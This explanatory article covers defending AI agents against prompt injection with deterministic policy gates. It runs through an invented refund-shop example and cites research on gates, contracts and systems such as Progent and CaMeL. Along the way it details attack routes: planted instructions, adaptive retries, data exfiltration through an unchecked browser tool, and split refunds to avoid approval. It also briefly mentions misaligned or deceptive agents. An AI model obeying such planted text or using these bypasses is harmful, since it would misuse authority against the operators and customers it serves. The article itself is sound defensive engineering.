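# Adversarial inputs against AI systems with a separate policy check

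## What is a gated AI system, and what does its attacker control?

In a gated AI system, an AI model reads inputs and proposes actions, and a separate set of rules determines which actions go ahead. This separation matters because companies now connect language models to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and command lines. Engineers call a model with these connections an agent. An agent can send money or delete files, and it also reads a lot of text written by strangers, some of whom are trying to steer the agent.

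The *proposer* is the AI model, which can propose actions but cannot carry them out. The *gate* is the rule-based check that allows or denies each proposed action, and the *policy* is the set of rules the gate applies. The *executor* is ordinary software that carries out the actions the gate allows. Only the executor holds the passwords and keys those actions require, so the proposer can reach the payment system only through the gate.

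### One refund, step by step

Take an online shop whose customer-service agent issues refunds. Both the shop and its policy are invented:

1. The order exists.
2. The refund does not exceed the price paid.
3. The money returns to the card that paid for the order.
4. A refund above $200 needs the approval of a member of staff.

A customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The proposer reads the message, finds the order number and writes a proposal in a set format: refund, order 5513, $80, original card. The gate looks up the order in the shop's records, which show what the customer paid and with which card. All the conditions hold and the amount is under $200, so the gate allows the refund and the executor instructs the payment company. If the proposal had been for $800, the gate would have denied it and told the proposer, which could then have proposed something else.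 A full refund on a $450 coffee machine would have waited for a person to decide.

The gate takes the price in this check from the order records. If it took the price from the proposal instead, it would be comparing the proposer's claim with itself, and rule 2 would be useless.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call the same arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" and give a refund above an authority limit as one example. They add a limit on the number of steps, so a model whose proposals keep failing cannot retry forever. They also treat the model's statement that it has finished as a proposal, which the rules accept only on recorded evidence. They say the pattern limits what can happen but leaves open whether an allowed action is the best one, and they report a single demonstration run and no measurement of the pattern by itself.

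### Reasons, form and effect

A policy is *fixed* when its rules do not change in response to anything the model reads. The shop's manager may raise the $200 limit, but nothing in a customer's email can change it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, similarly allows the agent to request actions but not to change the policy or issue approvals.

A gate with fixed rules can still allow different actions at different times. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a gate that keeps a running state. In one example, the agent starts with a set of tools, can gain more from trusted inputs, and loses certain tools once it has read untrusted text. An attacker's email can therefore affect what the gate allows next, but only by taking tools away, and the designers chose in advance which ones.

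The other property is what the gate examines. Suppose the proposer asks for $80 on order 5513 and explains that the customer is a nurse who needs the money tonight. A check on the *stated reasons* would have to judge that story, so designers tend to give the job to another language model. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for command-line agents, says many commercial agents do this and objects that the second model is open to the same manipulation as the first. A check on the *form* of the action examines the request as written, meaning the tool name and field values. A check on the *effect* examines what the action would change, which here is the transfer of $80 from the shop's account to a particular card.

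A refund request shows almost exactly what it will do, because the payment interface does one thing and its fields specify the details. A command line is harder to check this way, because many different commands can delete the same file and a script's name reveals little about what the script will do. *Tether* therefore holds file changes in a temporary layer and delays network requests. Both take effect only if the policy permits every action so far; otherwise the system discards them. *Kairos* (2026) places its gate at the edge of the sealed environment in which the agent runs. Tool calls and scripts that the agent wrote both reach that edge as the same kind of event.

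An *outcome-based* gate checks what an action would change and ignores the reasons for it. The refund gate is outcome-based, so it would treat the nurse exactly as it treats a customer who gives no reason. It would also refund a customer who lies about the cracked lid, because the policy has no rule about lids.

Gates that ignore reasons still differ in which facts they check. *ConfGuard* (2026), a gate for agents that plan industrial machine maintenance, contrasts its approach with that of most existing gates, which check *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have written it. ConfGuard checks whether a value is physically consistent with a model of the machine. A false reading from a trusted sensor would pass a provenance check but might fail the physical one. A system can run both checks.

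### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called this kind of gate a reference monitor, and security engineers still use the name. Anderson was reporting to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program on the machine. Controlling who can log in does not stop such a user, so the reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

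Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. He then checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse. A language model with billions of learned parameters is much further from meeting the size requirement, which is a good reason to keep it outside the gate.

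Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave eight design principles for protection mechanisms, several of which apply to the refund gate. The system should allow only what is explicitly permitted, so that it denies any request nobody anticipated. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions shows up quickly because somebody complains about being refused, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years. The design should not depend on secrecy, so a defender should expect the attacker to know the $200 limit. A lock that needs two keys held by different parties is stronger than one that needs a single key, and the rule that sends large refunds to a member of staff applies this principle.

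The advice to companies in 2026 has hardly changed. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, write that "the model is never the control." They call denying each tool call by default the most critical pattern for securing agents.

### Prompt injection

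The attacker of an AI agent writes prose instead of the programs that the malicious user of 1972 wrote. *Prompt injection* is text planted in what a model reads to make it follow the attacker instead of the people it works for. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model. For example, a customer opens the shop's chat window and tells the agent to disregard its instructions and refund $800. In the indirect form, the text is in something the agent fetches while working, such as an attachment, a product review or a web page, and whoever gave the agent its task may know nothing about it. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) trace the direct form to Perez and Ribeiro's work on the language model GPT-3 and credit Greshake and colleagues with characterising the indirect form.

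Both work because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream. The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the order record reach it as a single sequence, and it computes its next words from the whole sequence. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps the command separate from the customer's name, so a name that happens to be a command does no damage. Developers mark which parts of the model's input are instructions and train the model to give those parts precedence, but this training can fail on an input that nobody tried. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a study by Zverev and colleagues in which the models evaluated did poorly at keeping instructions and data apart.

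The resulting harm has a precedent in ordinary software. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to distinguish its own authority from the user's when writing to a file.

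A *confused deputy* is a program tricked in this way into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that an agent under prompt injection is another case, because it acts with the authority of the user or the company while an attacker's data steers it. The refund agent can't provide its service without the power to issue refunds, so a defence has to limit that power to refunds the shop would accept.

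### What the attacker can do

How good a defence looks depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The weakest attacker gets only one. Aljumaily and colleagues distinguish three versions of this attacker, which differ only in how the instruction is worded: plainly, with a claim of authority, or in disguise. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and changes the attack when it fails. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the adaptive attacker makes up to 25 attempts and remembers which variants the defence blocked.

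Their trial with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gives a feel for the difference. The model had a document to summarise, and the document contained a planted request for an action. When the text claimed that the document's owner required the action, the model went along in 50% of 24 samples. When the text posed as an urgent system notice, the figure was 4%. An attacker with a single try who picks the second wording will nearly always fail. An attacker with several tries finds the first wording and repeats it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

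1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.5, this comes to 87.5% after three attempts and 99.9% after ten. Aljumaily and colleagues, allowing for the small samples, estimate 86.1% and 99.6%. These figures measure how often the model complies, before any gate is applied.

Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which may resist far better. But by the formula, even a 1% success rate per attempt gives the attacker an even chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts, and sending 69 emails costs almost nothing. *Kairos* also cites a public challenge in which participants defeated deployed defences once they could iterate.

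In the worst case, called a *compromised model*, the proposer always does what the attacker wants. Few real attacks achieve that much control, but assuming it means the defender does not have to estimate how easily the model can be manipulated. The assumption also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as those caused by misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), which *Tether* lists beside prompt injection as a cause of harmful actions. *Agenra* adopts the same standard and aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

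Aljumaily and colleagues assume that even this attacker cannot reach the gate, the policy, the software behind each tool or the channel for human approval. In the shop, the attacker controls the emails, the attachments and, in the worst case, every word the proposer writes, but not the policy file or the payment software. The order records are also out of reach only as long as no customer can write to them. *Agenra* acknowledges a weakness of this sort, in which a compromised address directory can return the wrong address while the gate follows its rules correctly.

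### Counting successes

Researchers compare defences by *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Some studies instead count campaigns of repeated attempts, and a campaign succeeds if any attempt in it does. A rate of 8% per campaign of 25 attempts is therefore a much better result for the defender than 8% per attempt.

In a gated system, the attack success rate has to count executed actions. An attack may get the proposer to request an $800 refund on the kettle, but if the gate denies the request, the attacker has gained nothing. Aljumaily and colleagues report proposed and executed actions separately. They count executed actions with a program that compares what happened with what the user's request authorised, without consulting the defence under test.

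The rate also counts all successes equally, whether the attacker gets a $15 refund or the whole customer database. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore add a harm score from 0 to 10. Writing an unauthorised file scores 3, changing the setting of an industrial controller scores 9, and sending out confidential data scores 10. The score depends on the tool used, not the content, so a false safety report in a permitted file still scores only 3.

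## Why can't a manipulated model talk the gate round?

The refund gate decides from the proposed action, *a*, and the state, *s*, meaning the facts it looks up for itself in the shop's records. It is a function:

*g*(*a*, *s*) = allow or deny

The gate *g* does not take the proposer's reasoning, *r*, as an input, so it gives the same verdict to any two proposals with the same action in the same state, whatever their explanations. The gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) judges computer commands in this way. It never receives the model's input, and the study does not examine why the model proposed a given command.

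This invariance doesn't protect much by itself, because an attacker who gains nothing by making the model give a better reason can make it propose a different action. Let the permitted set, *P*(*s*), be the actions that *g* allows in state *s*. The executor carries out only actions that the gate has allowed, so every executed action belongs to *P*(*s*), whatever is proposed and even if the model is compromised. An attacker with complete control of the proposer can choose which permitted action happens, and when, but cannot get any other action carried out.

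An agent takes many actions, and each one can change the state for the next. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves the result for whole sequences of actions. Its gate allows an action only if the target is in scope, the action's type is on the allowed list and not on the forbidden list, its cost fits the remaining budget, and any data flow it declares goes to an approved destination. The proof is by induction on the record of executed actions. An empty record breaks no rule. If the record so far breaks no rule, it still breaks none after the gate's next decision, because a denial leaves it unchanged and an allowed action adds one entry that has passed every test. So no record the gate can produce breaks a rule.

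The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, so it holds even if the agent is under prompt injection or is only pretending to share its operator's aims. David and colleagues checked the core theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This check can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a real installation meets them.

The running example is an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses. It is allowed to send up to 10,000 read-only requests to the client's domain. A page on the site contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send its findings to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the gate denies the request because the address is out of scope. It would deny the same request if the agent had made it by mistake.

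### Theorem 4.1

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states the single-action version as Theorem 4.1. In its design, the model chooses from a finite list of action types, each with parameters of a fixed kind. An authorisation function, σ, takes the action, its parameters and the context, including the user's identity and the labels on the data, and returns allow or deny. Trusted software turns an allowed action into the real tool call.

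The theorem assumes only that σ is correctly implemented, meaning that it is deterministic, it is not a language model, and the system consults it for every action. Under that assumption, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies.

Bhattarai and Vu give no proof, and the theorem hardly needs one, since the assumption almost contains the conclusion. Of the three requirements, determinism protects the gate less than it seems to. A language model that always returned the same answer to the same input would be deterministic, but if it read the proposer's reasons, *r*, an attacker could search for a reason it accepts, and that reason would then work every time. The protection comes from leaving *r* out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate with both features, as a deterministic test of the proposed tool call and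 the current state.

A language model that judged only *a* and *s* would also be unaffected by the proposer's explanations. But its permitted set would be whatever its training produced, and nobody could write that set down and inspect it. The attacker could look for odd parameter values that the model misjudges.

Bhattarai and Vu limit their theorem to authorisation, and the model may still suggest unsafe things in text. They separate authorisation from overall safety with the example of a user who has permission to send email and sends something harmful. The shop's compromised model could likewise tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't, and a gate on refunds wouldn't prevent this. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the inherent limits of such systems, since a poisoned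 document can still produce a misleading summary that a person acts on.

### The conditions

Every action has to pass the gate. If the refund agent also had a command line on the server that holds the payment password, a compromised model could pay out money without proposing a refund. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore requires isolation as well as a gate, because the gate covers every action only if the agent has no other way to act. Similarly, David and colleagues' theorem no longer applies if even one tool bypasses the gate.

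A bypass may look like ordinary tool use. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing, where a filter checks outgoing email for sensitive data but nothing checks the browser. The agent fetches the data from the database, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in the browser. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, also calculates that a monitor covering 99% of the ways to act has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent actions. This understates the risk from an attacker, because someone who knows where the gap is will use it on the first action.

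The attacker must also be unable to change the gate or the policy. A proposer that could edit the policy file could raise the $200 limit to $20,000 and then make a proposal that the gate would correctly allow. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs as a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot change its rules. Progent, another gate for tool calls, is less strict. In the configuration that Narisetty and colleagues tested, a language model can widen the list of allowed calls after reading what the tools returned, so an attacker's text can influence the policy. Their attack on that model did no better on average than an ordinary injection. They describe the result as preliminary, from one hand-written attack on one weak agent. The possibility of such influence is enough to matter for the argument here, because it means the policy is no longer fixed.

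The gate also needs accurate information, or it will apply its rules correctly to a false record. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* explicitly requires that the attacker cannot write to the sources the gate relies on, and it rules out using a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

The invariance also depends on this condition. Suppose the shop adds a "refund justified" field to each order, lets the agent fill in "yes" or "no" after reading the customer's message, and adds a rule that the field must contain "yes". The gate still computes *g*(*a*, *s*), and its code contains no language model, but *s* now includes the model's answer. An attacker who persuades the model to enter "yes" can therefore change the gate's decision.

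The gate must check the same action that the executor carries out. If the gate reads the amount field in cents and the payment software reads it in dollars, the gate approves a proposal for "18000" as $180 and the software pays out $18,000. David and colleagues include a subtler case in their website example, where an approved request to the client's site returns a redirect to a different domain. Their gate treats the redirect as a new action and denies it. If the gate had approved the first address and let the browser follow the redirect, the browser would have visited a domain the gate hadn't checked.

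These four conditions guarantee that every executed action is permitted. For the shop to be safe, the policy must also forbid every harmful action, so that *P*(*s*) contains none. The theorems don't prove that it does, and the gate will let through any harmful action that the policy permits.

### The largest loss the rules allow

Suppose an attacker has bought a $180 blender from the shop and fully controls the proposer model. The model proposes a $5,000 refund on that order, and the gate denies it because the amount exceeds the price. The model can add an apology, a threat or an invented court order without changing the verdict. If the model then proposes refunding $180 to the original card, the gate allows it, even though the blender works, because the proposal satisfies all four rules.

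The shop should be able to work out the most it could lose in this way from the policy alone, without estimating how easily the model gives in. But the price rule compares the price with one refund at a time, and no rule mentions earlier refunds. The blender order therefore passes every time, and after *k* refunds the shop has lost $180 × *k*. The policy sets no limit on this loss, though the payment company might refuse the second refund.

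The repair is to compare the price with the total refunded on the order. Now no order can lose more than its price. The approval rule needs the same change, since the model could otherwise return the $450 for the coffee machine in slices of $200, $200 and $50, none of which needs approval. With both rules applied to totals, an order with price *p*ᵢ can lose at most the smaller of *p*ᵢ and $200 before a person has to agree, and for all orders together

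largest loss = Σ min(*p*ᵢ, 200)

Suppose the records hold 2,500 orders of at most $200, averaging $60, and 500 larger orders. Unapproved refunds could total $150,000 on the smaller orders and $100,000 on the larger ones, at $200 each, for a loss of $250,000. The attacker would get little of this money because each refund goes to the card that paid, but the shop would still lose it. Another rule that caps unapproved refunds at $2,000 a day limits this loss to $2,000 for each day until somebody notices. Refunds that staff approve would add to the loss, and an attacker may deceive staff too.

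A cap like this depends on how the system counts spending. David and colleagues' budget rule adds the cost of the proposed action to the cost of everything already executed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends this to agents that delegate work to other agents. A sub-agent inherits the amount already spent, and the system updates the total before each action executes. The proof that a hijacked sub-agent can do only limited damage depends on this shared count. If the shop ran ten refund agents, each with its own $2,000 counter, the daily limit would be $20,000. Simultaneous proposals cause a similar problem, because two $180 refunds could both pass when only $200 of the budget is left. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore requires a system that issues tool calls in parallel to present them to the gate one after another.

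The bound doesn't depend on how likely each attempt is to succeed or how many attempts the attacker makes. Defences inside the model have no such bound. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, under attack from text planted in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repeated attempts against the refund agent also make the attacker more likely to get everything the policy permits, but they don't expand what it permits.

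### A check that reads the explanation

If the check also takes the model's reasoning *r* as input, its verdict is *h*(*a*, *s*, *r*). A compromised model writes both *a* and *r*, so an action can go through if there is some explanation that would get it allowed. If *h* is a language model, nobody can list the actions for which such an explanation exists.

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a defence that combines both kinds of check. A separate model, the planner, receives only the user's instruction and the list of tools, never the emails or web pages that the agent reads. It writes down the actions the task should need. Stage I compares each action the agent proposes with this plan by exact matching:

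- If the action is in the plan, it passes.
- If the plan doesn't use that tool at all, Stage I blocks the action.
- If the tool is in the plan but the parameters differ, the action goes to Stage II.

In Stage II, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless. It receives the instruction, the plan, the proposed action and the reasoning the agent wrote before proposing it.

The invariance argument covers Stage I, because an attacker's text reaches neither the planner nor the matching rule, but it doesn't cover Stage II. In Gong and Deng's example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, while planted text steers it towards a system folder. The tool matches but the parameter doesn't, so a language model decides, using an explanation from an agent that the attacker may control. Gong and Deng themselves criticise an earlier defence on the ground that an attacker who hijacks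 a model probably manipulates its reasoning too.

In their tests, Stage II reduced false blocks, the legitimate actions that a gate denies, without letting any attacks through. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, and told the agent in its prompt to obey any command it found in a tool's output. The attack success rate was 72.8% without a defence and 0% with either Stage I alone or both stages. Adding Stage II cut the false-block rate from 27% to about 1% on cases about direct harm, such as transferring money, and from 38% to about 3% on cases about data theft. This is a real gain, because a gate that denies a quarter of legitimate actions is close to unusable.

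The 0% result is weaker evidence about Stage II than about Stage I. InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so most attacks probably call a tool that isn't in the plan, and Stage I stops those before the second model sees them. Gong and Deng consider an attacker who plants text in the parameters to sway Stage II. They argue that format checks on fields such as dates would usually break the attempt, but they didn't test the attack, and they don't discuss persuasive reasoning. They also acknowledge that for an instruction like "pay the bill in the email", the planner can't know the right amount or payee. Such a payment will normally reach Stage II, where the values may come straight from the attacker.

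Withholding the agent's reasoning from Stage II would remove the easiest way to influence it. But the second model would still read the parameters, which are also text the attacker can influence, so the argument that a manipulated model can't persuade the gate would still fail.

In March 2026, Microsoft decided to keep language models out of the allow-or-deny step. *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record for its toolkit for governing agents, specifies written rules for the decision instead. One reason is speed. The toolkit evaluates its rules in under a millisecond, while guards that use a language model add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The other reasons concern reliability. Developers must be able to test and audit decisions, so these cannot depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". The drawback, which Microsoft accepts, is that any subtle judgement about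 free text has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the rules. None of the stated reasons involves an attacker, so the invariance argument is a further reason for the same design.

### Is the theorem trivial?

McCann's design guarantees that a system enforces its policy. He grants at the outset that the policy must still settle the hard question of which actions are harmful, and he adds that "a structurally governed system with a bad policy faithfully executes the bad policy." A critic might object that this guarantee achieves little, because an executor that carries out only what the policy allows obviously carries out nothing the policy forbids.

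The critic is right that the gate moves the problem, but moving it also makes it easier to solve. To trust a refund agent without a gate, the shop would have to know that no possible message could make the model pay out wrongly, and nobody can check every message. With a gate, it only has to check whether four short rules permit a wrong payment. Reading those rules was enough to find that they allow endless payments on the blender order. The shop can do this work before any attack, and an attacker can't undo it by writing a better email.

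McCann supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour complies with a given policy, unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything. Checking one structured request against a list of permissions is easy by comparison. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and doesn't show that any particular model is impossible to assess. The practical case for gates depends more on how short a policy can be than on undecidability.

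The critic has a better case when harm depends on something in neither *a* nor *s*. *Kairos* points out that a gate that can only allow or refuse must decide based on what has happened so far, but whether an action is legitimate often depends on the user's intent, which nobody can specify in advance. Such a gate will refuse some honest work or let some attacks through. Bhattarai and Vu say the objection they take most seriously is that the gate is hard to design. They answer that the gate only has to enforce policies that people have written, that those policies can be conservative, and that blocking some legitimate work is acceptable.

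That only partly protects the shop. An honest customer with a broken blender and an attacker with a working one lead to the same proposal in the same state, so no rule based only on the proposal and the state can tell the two apart. The shop can add a fact to the state, for instance by refunding only after the warehouse has scanned the returned blender. For an $80 kettle with a cracked lid, the return may cost more than it saves, in which case the shop is better off paying some false claims and keeping the daily cap low.

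## How are gates built?

The simplest gate is a list of permitted tools. It reads only the tool name in each proposal and allows the call if the name is on the list. The shop's list might contain "look up order", "reply to customer" and "refund". An attacker who controls the proposer can't delete files or change passwords, because the list has no tool for either. But the attacker can refund any amount to any card, because this gate checks neither.

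Progressively stricter gates also check a call's arguments (the values in its fields), then the shop's records, and then the agent's assigned task. Aljumaily and colleagues compared several gates of this kind on 33 attack variants, each of which causes an unauthorised effect unless blocked. The plain tool list would have admitted 27 of them.

A gate can also hide forbidden tools from the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a gate called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, this gate identifies the tools that the policy would always deny and leaves them off the list it gives the model. AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it hasn't been shown. A compromised model could still guess a common tool name, so the protection comes from denying the call, and the shorter list mostly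 reduces wasted attempts.

### Checking the arguments

A gate that reads arguments can cap a refund or restrict email to the company's own addresses. AgentCore's rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for policies of this sort. A Cedar rule for the refunds that the agent may make without a member of staff might look like this, with simplified names:

```
permit (principal, action == "Refund", resource)
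when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The principal is whoever the agent is acting for, and `context.input` holds the arguments of the call. Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Argument checks are easy to write badly. Aljumaily and colleagues built a naive version, which would have admitted 18 of the 33 variants, and a hardened one, which would have admitted 6. Many of the variants disguise an argument, for example by adding a second recipient to an email, using a web address that resembles an approved one, or writing a number as text. A check can defeat many of these disguises by converting each argument to a standard form before comparing it with the rule. The two versions performed alike against attackers who didn't vary their arguments, so a test with only those attacks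 would have missed the naive version's weakness.

Even a perfect argument check can use only the information in the request. It would allow a $150 refund on a $30 order, because the order's price isn't one of the arguments.

### Reading the records

Adding the price to the arguments doesn't help if the model fills it in. One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The gate takes the current time from its own system but the order date from the model's tool call, so a compromised model can pass the check by giving a recent date. AWS explicitly distinguishes these two kinds of input for another rule, which gives discounts to platinum customers. The customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model.

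A gate can close this gap by looking up the order date in the current records. Cedar evaluates its rules against the facts that arrive with a request, so other software has to look up the date. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how AgentCore lets customers run their own code before or after each tool call. The shop could use that code to fetch the true date.

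With access to the records, the policy can compare a refund with the price, the card and earlier refunds on the same order, but it still can't express whether anybody wanted the refund. If a staff member asks the agent to summarise the week's complaints, and a planted sentence makes it refund a blender instead, the refund may satisfy every rule about orders and cards.

### Contracts

A more systematic way to write state checks is to give each tool a contract. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, use a notation that Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs:

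{*P*} *t* {*Q*}

Here *t* is the tool, the *precondition* *P* must be true before it runs, and the *postcondition* *Q* must be true afterwards. For the shop's refund tool, *P* could require that the earlier refunds plus the new amount don't exceed the price. *Q* could require that the order's refund total has risen by exactly that amount and that no other order has changed. A postcondition is the most direct form of outcome check because it describes the state the action should leave behind, regardless of how the action came about.

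ToolGate keeps a record of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. When the model requests a tool, the system first discards any candidate whose precondition is false in that record. It then runs the chosen tool and checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result passes, the system adds it to the record. Otherwise, it discards the result and leaves the record unchanged.

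By the time ToolGate checks the postcondition of a refund, the money has gone. Throwing away the result keeps a false fact out of the record but doesn't bring the money back. If the payment succeeds but the payment company's confirmation comes back empty, ToolGate rejects the confirmation, so the record still shows no refund and the precondition would allow the same refund again. The record also changes only through ToolGate's own verified calls, so it wouldn't include a refund that a member of staff issued by hand. A refund gate should therefore test its precondition against the live order records.

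Liu and colleagues designed ToolGate to make agents more reliable, and their tests include no attacker. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses tools from real systems, the contracts rejected 29.4% of tool calls, 17.6% at the precondition and 11.8% at the postcondition. Empty results alone made up 6.3% of calls. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the average success rate was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions. Checking results therefore catches many accidental errors, but the postcondition check, which gave more of the benefit, runs after the tool call and so too late to stop an attack.

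### Predicting the effect

A postcondition can work as a gate if the system can calculate the new state before it acts. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* would produce from state *s*. The gate then allows the action only if the postcondition holds for the predicted state:

*g*(*a*, *s*) = allow if *Q*(*s*, *f*(*s*, *a*)) is true, and deny otherwise

For a refund, *f* adds the proposed amount to the total already refunded on the order, and the gate compares the sum with the price. The only details of the payment that the gate needs are the amount, the order and the card.

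A machine setting is nearly as good a case. The request contains the new value, so the gate can read exactly what the setting will be. But whether the machine will then overheat depends on physics. A gate such as ConfGuard compares values with a model of the machine, so it is only as accurate as that model.

For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), there is usually no such *f*, because the command may run a script that downloads another program, and its effect may depend on files that change between the check and the execution. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes how agents such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code typically deal with this. The operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, and a permission system matches commands against text patterns, asks the user, or does both. The sandbox limits a command's effects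 but doesn't predict them, and the patterns check only the command's form. Tether's temporary layer avoids the problem for files, because the gate can inspect the actual changes.

Zhou and colleagues propose having the agent write its programs in a restricted language instead. They use Haskell, in which a program's type shows what kind of value it returns and whether it can access files or the network. If the developer asks for a program that only returns a whole number, the type checker will reject, before anything runs, a program that also deletes files. Their system, ELBA, can also enforce finer rules. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries that it fetched from the computer-science database DBLP. It can sort and filter the entries, but it cannot construct a trusted entry from text that it made up.

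The type checker establishes that every possible run stays within the permitted kinds of effect. This is enough for a gate, even though the checker doesn't predict which entry the program will write. Some checks still have to happen at runtime. When a program opens a file, for instance, ELBA follows any links in the path and refuses if they lead outside the permitted folder. With this approach, coding agents also lose the convenience of the ordinary command line, which is a large part of what makes them useful.

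An email is harder still to check. A gate can calculate who will receive it and which files it will carry, but the recipient's reaction often matters more, and that depends on what the text means. No postcondition on the mail server can distinguish a true delivery date from a false one. The policy can restrict who receives the email and where its contents came from, but a person or another model has to judge whether it is misleading.

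### Permissions for one task

The strictest gates also consider the current task, so a request to summarise complaints would not give permission to issue refunds. Aljumaily and colleagues' version would have admitted 1 of the 33 attack variants, compared with 6 for the hardened argument check. The task limit doesn't account for all of that difference, because this gate also restricts where confidential data may go. None of the gates they compared looks up database records, so their results don't show how much such lookups add. They wrote both the attacks and the gates, and an outsider might have found variants they didn't think of.

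Someone has to turn the task into permissions. A company can do this by hand if its agent handles ten kinds of task, but a general assistant gets a different request every time. In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy consists of rules that allow or forbid particular calls with particular arguments. An ordinary program then checks every call against these rules. It applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

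Their example shows why a policy drafted only once is too rigid. A user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists as the week's jobs. At the start, the task clearly needs only one call, a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages. But one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and it reaches the agent the same way Alice's request did, as text returned by a tool.

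After each step, a language model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it drafts a new policy with the tool's output in view. That draft may be the attacker's work, so Progent compares it with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

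that is, if it allows nothing that the old policy denied. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Any expansion needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. In their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, 6% of updates needed approval.

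The solver checks only that an update adds no permissions, so a wrong update can still pass. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and a poisoned tool result leads the drafting model to restrict them to the attacker's account. This update only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically. The attacker gains no new permission, but the policy now blocks messages to the intended recipient and allows them only to the attacker.

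The guarantee also depends on an approver who sometimes refuses expansions. Progent can send expansions to a person, reject them all or accept them all. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues accept them all, to imitate a careless user. That leaves only a language model that has read the attacker's text to stop a harmful expansion, much as in the configuration that Narisetty and colleagues attacked.

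### CaMeL: a plan and a trail for every value

Restricting which tools an assistant can call doesn't protect the values it passes to them. If the task is to email Bob, an attacker may only need to substitute a different address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses both unauthorized tool calls and altered values. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) with an example in which a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

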